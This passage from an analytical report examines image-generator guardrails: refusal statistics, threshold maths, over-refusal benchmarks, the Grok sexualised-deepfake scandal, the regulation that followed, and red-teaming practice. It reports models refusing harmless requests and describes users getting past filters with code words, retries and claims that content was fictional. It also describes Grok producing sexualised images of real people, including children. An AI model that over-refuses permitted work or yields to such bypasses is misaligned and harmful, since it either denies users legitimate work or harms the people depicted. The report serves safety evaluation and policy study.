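| Human red teaming | Yes | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | No | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Automated red teaming | Yes | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | No | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic prompts | Yes | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the human red-teaming data, the chat model's refusals cut violations from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If both rates are percentages of the same set of requests, the chat model refused about five more allowed requests for each forbidden image it prevented.

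On realistic prompts, the chat model made little difference to either score. Violations fell from 7.1% to 6.8%, and over-refusals rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. Ordinary requests seldom look suspicious, so a cautious chat model has fewer chances to refuse them wrongly. Red teamers, by contrast, write many requests close to the boundary, where allowed and forbidden ones look alike.

Over-refusals rose most for violent, abusive and hateful imagery. In the 1,266 human red-teaming examples in this category, they rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, while violations fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. OpenAI's new rules for this category depended heavily on context. The chat model had no image to examine, and its caution came from its general safety training, so it may not have learned the finer distinctions in the image policy. For erotic content, where the rule was simpler, over-refusals in the human data rose only from 8.8%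 to 11.6%.

OpenAI did not explain what the scores are percentages of, which can change their meaning. Suppose a test contains 1,000 realistic prompts, of which 100 ask for forbidden images, and harmless prompts never produce violations. If a not_unsafe score of 0.932 covers all 1,000 prompts, the system failed on 68% of the forbidden requests. If the score covers only the 100 forbidden requests, the system failed on about 7% of them.

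The same problem affects over-refusals. If 200 of 1,000 red-teaming requests were permissible, an over-refusal rate of 14.4% could mean 144 wrong refusals if it is a share of all requests, or about 29 if it is a share of the permissible ones.

The system also did worse at avoiding violations on realistic prompts than on hostile ones, which is odd. The realistic test may have included a larger share of plainly forbidden requests, or OpenAI may have used the red teamers' findings to fix weaknesses before running the final test. OpenAI wrote that the realistic prompts came from "across different safety categories" and that they represented actual use. They are very unlikely to have been a random sample of everything people ask for, because 6.8% would then be a surprisingly high share of forbidden images.

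Some of the scores can't be simple proportions. The human red-teaming data had only 25 examples of instructions for illicit activities, so a simple proportion would be a multiple of 0.04, but the system scored 0.999 and 0.959 on them. Perhaps OpenAI ran each example many times or averaged partial marks from the automatic grader.

Neither score detects a wrong image produced by a well-meant correction, but OpenAI's separate demographic tests covered some errors of this kind.

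### When nearly every request is harmless

A guardrail with high recall and a low false alarm rate can still block more allowed requests than violations. Suppose users send one million requests, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) violate the policy. A check with 97% recall and a 1% false alarm rate blocks 970 of the violations and misses 30. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 allowed requests.

The check has therefore blocked 10,960 requests, and only about 9% of them violated the policy. This share is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that violate the policy, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

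$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f} = \frac{0.00097}{0.00097 + 0.00999} \approx 0.09$$

Precision is low because allowed requests outnumber violations by 999 to 1. For half of its refusals to be correct, the check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. With the figures in this example, a check on 4 billion images a week would wrongly refuse about 40 million requests and miss about 120,000 violations, if each image counts as one request.

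Suppose the developers make the check stricter, so that recall rises to 99% but the false alarm rate doubles to 2%. It would catch 20 more violations but wrongly refuse another 9,990 requests, or about 500 for each extra violation caught. That tradeoff would be absurd for slightly tasteless cartoons, but perhaps not for sexual images of real children.

A second check can reduce false alarms if it examines only what the first has flagged and must agree before the system blocks anything. If it confirms 97% of the real violations and clears 90% of the false alarms, the system blocks 941 violations and 999 allowed requests, and misses 59 violations instead of the 30 missed by the first check alone. In OpenAI's system, any layer could block a request alone. Adding such a layer can only increase both the violations caught and the allowed requests refused, which is the pattern in the GPT-4o scores.

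### Choosing a threshold

Many checks produce a probability, and developers must decide how high it should be before the system blocks a request. Let $p$ be the probability that a request violates the policy, $C_r$ the cost of a wrong refusal and $C_m$ the cost of a miss. Blocking the request is a mistake only if it was allowed, so the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p)C_r$. Allowing it is a mistake only if it was a violation, so the expected cost of allowing it is $pC_m$. The system should block when

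$$pC_m > (1-p)C_r$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_m}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The worse a miss is compared with a wrong refusal, the lower the threshold.

For satire, the two kinds of error might be about equally harmful. Showing a cruel cartoon of a president does some harm, but so does refusing a fair one. For child abuse imagery, suppose wrongly allowing an image is 10,000 times worse than wrongly refusing one. The threshold for refusal is then 1/10,001, or about 0.01%.

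Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests for satire and 1,000 that might produce child abuse imagery, each with a 5% chance of violating the policy. In either group, allowing everything lets through 50 violations, and blocking everything wrongly refuses 950 requests. Suppose also that a wrong refusal or a satire violation counts as one unit of harm, and a child abuse imagery violation counts as 10,000. Allowing the satire then does 50 units of harm and blocking it does 950, so the system should allow it. Allowing the possible child abuse imagery does 500,000 units of harm and blocking it does 950, so the system should block it. A single threshold above 5% allows both groups and one below 5% blocks both, so any single threshold gets one group wrong.

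Each kind of harm needs its own threshold. The child abuse threshold is too low to apply to every policy violation, because when 0.1% of requests violate policy, even a request of average risk would exceed it.

OpenAI's classifier for uploaded photographs labels each picture as a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. OpenAI gave it a low threshold for the child label, so that it labels ambiguous cases as children. In a test with nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. It correctly labelled only 78% of the adults.

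Precision would probably be much lower on real uploads, because children made up more than half of the realistic people in the test. If 50 of 1,000 uploaded photographs showed children and the classifier mistook 20% of adults for children, it would flag 48 or 49 of the children and 190 adults. The rule would then mostly block edits to photographs of adults. OpenAI could reasonably accept this, since a young-looking adult who can't edit a photograph is harmed far less than a child whose picture is abused.

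Besides blocking or allowing a request, a system can ask what the picture is for, offer a safer version or send the case to a person. In November 2026 OpenAI offered approved organisations a classifier for child abuse images that returns scores, with trained reviewers making the decisions, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Each organisation can then decide which scores reviewers should look at first.

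The formula requires an accurate probability, but a classifier's estimates are likely to be worst for requests unlike its training data. It also requires a value for how bad each kind of error would be, which nobody can measure precisely. A company that counts reputational damage, as OpenAI's goals allow, may overestimate how bad an embarrassing but harmless picture is and underestimate harm that never makes the news.

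### Measuring over-refusal

Outside researchers can't see a company's thresholds, but they can send its image generator harmless requests that look dangerous. Cheng and colleagues built OVERT, a set of 4,600 such prompts in nine categories, including violence, privacy and copyright. They took most of the ideas from a set of harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into image requests. The same model then removed harmful prompts. People who checked samples of the remaining prompts judged more than 92% in each category to be harmless.

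Many of the prompts were still too innocuous to be useful, so the researchers sent each one eight times to Chameleon, a model from Meta, and kept those it refused often enough. They tested image generators on 1,800 of the prompts and on 1,785 harmful counterparts. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
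|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

The researchers chose prompts that a model had already refused, so these rates don't measure how often models refuse requests in ordinary use. The results are also partly dated, because OpenAI planned to shut down DALL-E 3 in May 2026, according to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

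Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. They called this a fundamental trade-off, though their own results suggest that it is far from fixed. Through the API, DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and also gave more safe responses to harmful ones. Changing a guardrail's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones can reduce both.

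DALL-E 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through the API. Cheng and colleagues guessed that ChatGPT had stricter filters because it served the general public. The GPT-4o scores suggest another possible cause: ChatGPT's chat model could refuse a request before the image filters examined it.

Some refusals did not fit any threshold, strict or lenient. In the category of illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of harmless prompts but only 67% of harmful ones. For example, it refused to draw a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but it produced an image for the paired harmful prompt, which asked for a realistic meeting of smugglers around a map.

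When the researchers rewrote the prompts about illegal activities, DALL-E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

OVERT assumes a policy that allows educational use of copyrighted work, and some companies may prefer a stricter rule. The researchers adapted the prompts to a rule allowing only works by dead authors, replacing requests about video game assets with ones about *Hamlet* and Van Gogh. A fair test of OpenAI's rule on living artists would require a similar adjustment.

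Later results suggest that companies still differ greatly. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tested for stereotypes, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and for 44.0% of those about race, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of requests. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. The 21.2% doesn't measure over-refusal alone, since the test also contained prompts that weren't neutral. Some subjects were also so abstract that a written answer might have been more useful than a picture.

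Google's refusals also made the stereotype scores harder to compare, because Nano Banana 2's average came from a different mix of prompts. A generator that refuses the most sensitive requests could look less biased only because it produced fewer pictures to judge.

GPT Image 2 can refuse acceptable requests. It declined to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, according to *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories. Across the models tested, researchers sometimes got past refusals by trying again or by saying that the content was fictitious. This helps honest users, but people with worse intentions can make the same claim.

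A low refusal rate can also come from leniency. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests requests for "functionally harmful" images, which may not look shocking but can do harm when used. A convincing forged document would be one example. Eleven image generators refused only 2.45% of these requests on average, and GPT Image 2 refused 5.38%. Its 0.3% refusal rate on the stereotype test therefore doesn't prove that it is good at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

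Irrelevant details can affect refusals too. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), researchers attached a blank picture to text requests sent to chat models that can read images. This greatly increased refusals of harmless requests that looked risky, but not of neutral ones. The researchers interpreted this as a shift in the models' threshold for refusing. They did not test image generators, but many of them use a chat model as their first layer, and users often attach photographs they want to edit. Tests that use only text prompts could miss the effect.

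### Whether to permit or restrict first

Jang argued for permitting more, first because developers cannot foresee every use. She wrote that after every launch, OpenAI discovered uses that nobody there had imagined, as well as some that seemed obvious in hindsight. She thought AI company employees should not be the arbiters of what people may create. She also objected to having to justify small everyday pleasures, such as better memes, against hypothetical worst cases. In her view, people rarely consider the good things that never happen because a company was afraid.

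The independent commentator Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he found her point about arbiters particularly persuasive. But rules that depend on context still need an arbiter. A company that allows some swastikas must judge each picture, or train a model to do so, whereas banning them all takes one decision. Someone at OpenAI also has to decide what counts as real-world harm.

A stronger reply is that the people who enjoy the new freedom are often not the people harmed by mistakes, as when a user's joke humiliates the person depicted. OpenAI may also have commercial motives. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that less restrictive competitors such as Elon Musk's xAI may have put pressure on the company. Such pressure wouldn't make Jang's argument wrong, but the possibility gives outsiders a reason to want test results.

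OpenAI itself argued for caution when it wrote about artists and children. It took what it called a conservative approach to living artists while it learned how creative people used the tool. It also banned edits of children's photographs until it could judge whether they were safe. A temporary ban can prevent harm from pictures that a company couldn't recall once they had spread across the internet. Jang wrote that the company chose to "play it safe" when a decision involved younger users.

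A ban keeps a company from collecting much of the evidence that would justify lifting it. The company can count the requests it refuses, but it never sees what people would have done with the pictures. Complaints may not help much, since many users will give up or switch to another tool. Cautious rules can also obstruct people with serious purposes, as Midjourney's word list did when it blocked medical illustrations.

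Both arguments start from the fact that a company doesn't know how people will use a new tool. They differ on which mistakes are acceptable while it learns. The argument for precaution is more convincing for children's photographs, where a mistake can do serious and permanent harm to someone who never agreed to the risk. It is weaker for most satire, where the target is usually powerful and the public has an interest in the joke. For photographs of private adults, the answer depends on the edit.

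OpenAI reported in *Collective alignment* (2025) that the more than 1,000 people it surveyed around the world largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. The survey concerned model behaviour in general, so it offers only indirect guidance on images. Most respondents have probably never found a fake photograph of themselves online, and those who have might consider it much more serious when a guardrail fails to block a harmful image.

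## December 2025 to December 2026: Grok, edited photographs and the legal duty to foresee misuse

In the last week of December 2025, large numbers of people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to put women in other people's photographs into bikinis or transparent clothes, as a few users had been doing since at least May. Within days Grok was producing thousands of sexualised pictures an hour, some of them of children. Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs X. Over the next year, regulators and courts in several countries considered whether the two companies should have foreseen this. The European Union banned systems whose makers fail to guard against foreseeable misuse of this kind.

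### What an uploaded photograph changes

An image generator that works only from text invents a face unless the user names someone it has learned to draw. If it also accepts photographs, it can depict anyone whose picture the user can find.

The words of the request also become less informative. "Change her outfit to a swimsuit" is an ordinary instruction from a shop that has photographed a paid model for its catalogue, but it is harassment if the attached photograph shows a classmate. A prompt-layer check that examined only the text would treat the two requests alike. Examining the photograph as well helps if it shows a child, but an adult classmate may look much the same as the paid model. The difference is whether the woman agreed, which neither the words nor the photograph can show.

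In June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that a fake image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, even though what it shows is false, and that a company needs express consent to make a sexualised one (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. X Corp. and xAI replied that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed because the companies built the tool, hosted it and made money from it.

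In the finding, the commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a general social network. Users can lie when they tick a consent box, and a live selfie would prove only that the user is one of the people in the photograph. The commissioner concluded that a company that can't check consent needs strong safeguards against making such images at all. Those safeguards will block some of the shop's legitimate requests, though it can still photograph the swimsuit itself.

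Unlike most image generators, X could tell whether the person requesting an edit had posted the photograph. In January 2026 a group of state attorneys general asked xAI to let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the Office of the Attorney General for D.C. That control would protect people who post their own pictures, but not someone whose former boyfriend posts them.

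### From May to December 2025

xAI's @Grok account answers users in public threads on X. It could generate images from March 2025 and edit them from about a month later. In May the technology news site 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes in photographs when users asked, leaving them in bikinis or lingerie.

In July xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. This is useful for retouching family pictures, but it also makes fakes more convincing.

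On 23 and 24 December, X users got an "Edit Image" button on pictures across the site, including other people's. The button took them to Grok's own website, where they could edit the picture and post the result on X. By 28 December the @Grok account had apologised for posting a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. X Corp. and xAI say they became aware of the problem that day and began searching for violating content.

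### Counting the images

Several groups tried to measure what was happening. They counted different things over different periods, so their figures are easy to confuse.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit | Images made by Grok | 25 December to 1 January | Over 20,000 images, 53% with people in "minimal attire" |
| Reuters | Requests to put women in bikinis | Ten minutes on 2 January | 102 attempts |
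| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | About 6,700 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children |

AI Forensics started from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% of the images, or 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini estimated the ages, and the category includes adults of 18 and people in any clothing. A more alarming subset of about 30 images, roughly 0.3% of those with minimal attire, showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. At the rate Oh measured a few days later, that share would mean about 19 such pictures an hour.

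Reuters counted attempts, including failed ones. Its count works out to about 600 an hour, less than a tenth of Oh's figure, but it covered only one kind of request over ten minutes, three days earlier.

Bloomberg published the figure of 6,700 an hour on 7 January, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* attributes it to Oh. The Canadian finding cites a separate press estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December. If that covers the same eleven days as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, it averages about 6,800 an hour, close to Oh's rate. The center's total averages about 11,400 an hour. The commissioner didn't endorse any of these totals, but the companies did not deny that the images existed.

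Grok's website and app are harder to study because images made there stay private unless the user shares a link. Wired reported that AI Forensics had recovered 800 items from them, and that almost 10% appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. The group could examine only what it recovered, so this percentage can't be reliably applied to everything users made there.

The companies' own figures are much less informative. X Corp. told the commissioner that it had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for its website and app. Without such a figure, xAI would also have had trouble telling whether its fixes there had worked.

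### Were the requests adversarial?

X Corp. and xAI blamed "adversarial users", who they said had deliberately got around the safeguards by using innocent-looking words as code for undressing someone. This was probably true of some users. OpenAI's testers had found in 2023 that harmless words could stand in for forbidden ones, and people on X could copy any wording that worked.

But many requests needed no code. Users replied to a woman's photograph, asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and got the picture.

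Some of these requests may not have broken xAI's rules, and those that didn't can't be called adversarial. xAI's policy prohibited sexualising children and showing a person's likeness "in a pornographic manner". A bikini isn't pornographic by most definitions, so a cruel edit that put an adult in one might have complied with the policy. Part of the fault in the adult cases therefore lay in the policy itself, but the rule on children was clear and the guardrail failed to enforce it.

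The requests should not have been out-of-distribution by December 2025 either. 404 Media's report was seven months old, and fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread on X almost two years before. Nobody can list every code word in advance, but attempts to undress women in photographs were among the easiest misuses to foresee.

xAI had foreseen it, in a sense. Its privacy impact assessment, a document in which a company works out how a product could harm people's privacy, said that a language model could be used to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Given its safeguards, xAI considered the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk.

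The commissioner faulted xAI for not considering that a large number of people might do this when the safeguards were too weak to stop them. Among other measures, xAI limited how many requests someone could make without logging in, so that it could trace serious abusers to an account and close it. That might deter a lone blackmailer, but it was little use against people on X, who already had accounts and were making their requests in public.

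xAI also assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that the account merely offered another way to reach existing functions and involved no new processing of data. This is correct as a description of the software, but @Grok posted its pictures in a public thread, sometimes directly beneath the original photograph. The same model with the same filters could do far more damage there than on a private page. X Corp.'s assessment covered an older image model, and the company didn't update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026.

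Some of xAI's filters searched for key words such as "child", but a user who uploads a photograph of a child does not need to type the word. xAI also filtered outputs and compared images with lists of known abuse material, but the commissioner judged from the results that the safeguards as a whole were insufficient.

### The restrictions and their gaps

In the first big restriction, the @Grok account stopped generating images for anyone without a paid subscription. This happened on 8 January 2026 according to the companies, or 9 January according to press reports. Free users could still make the same edits through the "Edit Image" button and through Grok's website and app. xAI says that on the same day it also blocked @Grok from producing sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people.

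On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also began blocking the generation of such images, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI blocks sexualised edits of real people* (2026). The passages quoted in that article covered Grok on X and did not mention the separate website and app. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had applied its protections to the website and app on the same day, but on 26 January CBS News reported that users could still undress people without their consent.

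AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images with people in minimal attire had fallen from over half to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall and the block on @Grok may have caused much of the drop, though some users had probably lost interest. X Corp. later claimed that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner pointed out that X Corp. hadn't given the original total, and that half of several million images would still be a great many.

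By 19 March, xAI had closed the Imagine section of its website and app to people who didn't pay. According to the Canadian finding, free users could still generate a limited amount through the chat section, although press reports described the change as a complete paywall.

A paywall is a crude guardrail because it applies regardless of what the user asks for. It blocks a teacher who wants a picture of a volcano but doesn't subscribe, while a harasser who pays can still use the tool. X argued that the paywall would improve accountability because subscribers are easier to identify. It also reduces the number of people who can misuse the tool on a whim, which matters when misuse spreads as a craze. But the company earns revenue from any abuse that continues.

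In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Hosting old images is a separate failure from generating new ones, because a better filter on new requests doesn't remove pictures already online.

### Design and testing under investigation

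The Canadian finding is the most detailed official account of how the companies designed and tested the feature. The commissioner concluded that "with forethought and anticipation" they could have built a safer tool with comparable benefits at a comparable cost. He also criticised them for taking more than ten days to introduce technical measures, and rejected X Corp.'s claim in its updated assessment that the incident showed its response procedure to be effective.

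The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They refused but accepted his other recommendations, including a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products, regular searches for images that get past the safeguards, and a yearly external audit that includes statistics on effectiveness. xAI also said it was developing a check that would consider the context of a prompt. In June the commissioner still considered the case unresolved because nobody had demonstrated that the new safeguards worked. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, took the finding as a warning that developers may be accountable for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

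American lawsuits make harsher claims, which the courts have not yet tested. A class action filed in January 2026 alleged that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, didn't use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. If that is true, xAI's later safeguards had more harmful output to block. California's attorney general also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the images, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

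Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" to win users, making weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", according to an Associated Press story that OPB published as *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). The companies had not responded to the AP's request for comment.

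Another copy of the story, HeadTopics' *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot harmed consumers, AGs argue*, reports more of Virginia's allegations about Grok's design. Grok's published system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, allegedly included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Virginia also claimed that users openly traded wordings that got around Grok's limits, that the companies were slow to respond, and that the January paywall "simply made that generation profitable".

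The instruction to assume good intent is a reasonable default when someone asks for a drawing of a soldier, because most users have an innocent purpose and a mistake does limited harm. OpenAI loosened its own rules in 2025 partly to avoid treating ordinary users as suspects. But the same default is a bad one for requests to undress a stranger, because the harm is severe and falls on someone other than the user.

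If the claim about the system prompt is right, it also undermines xAI's account, because users who succeed thanks to permissive instructions haven't circumvented anything. This allegation should be easier to check than claims about what executives wanted, because the instructions are published.

European regulators have concentrated on the platform, X. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had assessed the risk of British users seeing illegal images and removed such images quickly enough. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into how X limits risks and moderates content, and told the company to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Newsbeast's Greek-language report *Επίσημη έρευνα κατά του ΑΙ chatbot του Έλον Μασκ, Grok*. Those documents could show whether anyone tested the "Edit Image"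 button on photographs of strangers before the launch.

### The European ban

The EU's AI Act already prohibited a few uses of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their freely given consent. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe two situations in which a provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market.

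A provider can break the law in two ways. The first is to intend the system to make such material. This includes selling an app for undressing people in photographs, unless the app has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The second applies to general tools such as Grok, whose provider breaks the law if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

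To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art. They must also demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, taking account of known and foreseeable misuse. This includes foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification". When users still get around them, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct the problem. The measures suggested in the recitals cover almost every stage, from cleaning the training data to checking prompts and finished images.

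Under this standard, xAI's argument about adversarial users would be a weak defence. Swapping one word for another requires no technical modification, and other companies' testers had described the method years earlier. A provider could still defend itself if it responded promptly to a novel attack.

Downloadable models are a harder case. In 2022 anyone running Stable Diffusion could leave out its safety filter. The recitals say that corrective measures should take account of how a provider released its system, including open-source releases, but they don't make clear whether deleting a filter is a "significant" modification. The answer may determine how many safeguards a developer of open models has to build into the weights.

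The recitals explain the law and don't bind anyone by themselves, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that courts use them to interpret the articles. According to the recitals, the ban excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show explicit activity. A picture of a woman edited into an opaque bikini therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although pictures like that started the scandal. Transparent clothing would be covered if it revealed intimate parts. Canadian MPs went further in the spring of 2026, when they amended a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images.

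One reason for a narrow definition is that shops use AI to show customers in swimwear, and the recitals mention try-on apps as a legitimate use. Another is that a ban on revealing clothes would require someone to decide which clothes are too revealing. But a company whose guardrails blocked only what the law bans would permit much of what Grok's victims complained about.

The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added it in March 2026 while Parliament was adding its own version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The digital rights network EDRi complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the legislators had rushed the bans and used the wrong procedure, since the AI Act already provided a way to review its list of prohibitions. The speed may explain the gap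 for bikinis, though the wording is specific enough that the gap looks deliberate.

### British and American law

Other laws put more of the duty on the people who make or share the images. On 12 January 2026 the British government announced that it would bring a law into force that week making it a crime to create intimate images of people with AI without their consent. It also planned to ban apps made for "nudifying" photographs. That ban would cover tools sold for the purpose, but a general assistant that can do the same thing is harder to define, so the European test of foreseeable outcomes is useful.

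The American Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, the same month as the first reports about Grok. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. In January 2026 the Senate passed the Defiance Act, which would let victims sue the people who created the images, but the bill still needed House approval.

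For xAI, the Take It Down Act is mostly a duty to remove pictures after victims report them. It doesn't set rules for how an image generator is designed or tested. A victim has to find a picture before she can report it, and @Grok could produce new ones in response to any reply during the 48 hours allowed for removal. This may be why the states suing the company have relied on consumer protection laws, which let them challenge what it built and what it told the public.

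### When the test is itself a crime

Under the European rules, providers are expected to show that their safeguards work. The obvious test is to request forbidden images and count how many the system produces. For most categories, a tester can do this legally, then review and delete the resulting images. But if a safeguard against child sexual abuse material fails during a test, the system produces an image that is a crime to make or possess in many countries.

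British law treats realistic computer-made sexual images of children much like photographs. American federal law also covers them and has no general exemption for safety testing. A well-meaning tester who gets past a guardrail could therefore commit an offence. This gives developers a strong incentive to test less directly for these images than for other outputs, even though most people would consider them the worst a generator could produce.

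In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce this material. Authorised testers could try the complete system before its release and report how often it failed. The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

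Authorisation permits companies to test but doesn't require it. It also can't protect testers from other countries' laws, so a developer with staff in London and California would have to be careful about where it ran the tests and stored the results.

Developers without such permission have to rely on indirect tests. They can send prohibited requests to the prompt-layer check with the image model switched off and record which ones it blocks. This tests the check without creating any images, but it doesn't show what the model would have drawn from the requests that passed.

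Developers can also test a model's abilities separately. If a model can draw realistic children and explicit images of adults, its developer should assume that it can combine the two. The safest response is to remove sexual material from the training data, so that the model has less to combine. For photograph editing, developers can test whether the system will undress adult volunteers in their pictures. If it will, only its ability to recognise children protects them, and developers can test that legally on ordinary photographs, as OpenAI did in 2025.

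Companies compare uploads and generated images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, supplied by organisations such as the American centre NCMEC, so staff don't have to look at or keep the originals. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it was already using such fingerprints before the scandal. The method works well when someone uploads a known abuse image, but it can't recognise a picture that Grok has just made from a child's holiday photograph.

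## 2026: How developers test for hostile requests, and what the scores show

European law now expects developers to show that their safeguards withstand foreseeable misuse. Developers get much of their evidence from red teaming, which finds weaknesses, and from large automated tests, which estimate how often the guardrails fail. Finding one way past a guardrail doesn't show whether it fails on one hostile request in ten or one in a million. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on the company's video generator, has separate sections for red teaming and automated testing.

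### From a list of harms to a repeatable test

Red teaming starts with a list of what could go wrong and who might cause it. A product's intended uses can suggest ways to misuse it. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* lists photorealism, object removal and "attribute changes" among the strengths of the company's image model. A fraudster could use object removal to hide the damage on a car he is selling, and someone else could use attribute changes to alter a stranger's clothes in a photo. Testers should also imagine users with different levels of skill and patience, since a bored teenager will give up sooner than an organised criminal.

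The list needs revising as models improve. In 2023, DALL-E 3's scientific diagrams posed little danger, partly because they were inaccurate. For Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI requested pictures such as infographics that might help a novice make biological toxins, and had a bioweapons expert check the results. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI then wrote a biological safety policy for images and tested its monitor on 772 images of this kind. It described the monitor's recall and precision as "comparable" to those of its text systems, but published neither figure.

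OpenAI did not consider Images 2.0 a meaningful cyber risk, because image models can't create and run code in a way that would let attacks scale. But by September it was testing the cyber abilities of Images 2.5. OpenAI gave the image model questions written for language models, told it to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither version of Images 2.5 reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber or biological risk, though OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

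Once the developers have chosen which harms to test for, they recruit testers, who record the prompt, any uploaded pictures, the settings, the model version and the result of every attempt. The testers repeat promising attempts because results vary between runs. They also note which layer blocked each failed attempt. OpenAI's API can supply this information. A developer's forum post, *API Issue*, reports an error message showing that a check on the output had blocked the request as sexual.

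People or a grading model then decide which pictures break the policy. It is best to hide the guardrail's decision from them so that it can't influence theirs. The developers fix the weakness, perhaps by retraining a classifier or rewriting an unclear rule. The testers then try variations on the original attack, because a fix that blocks only its exact wording is easy to get around.

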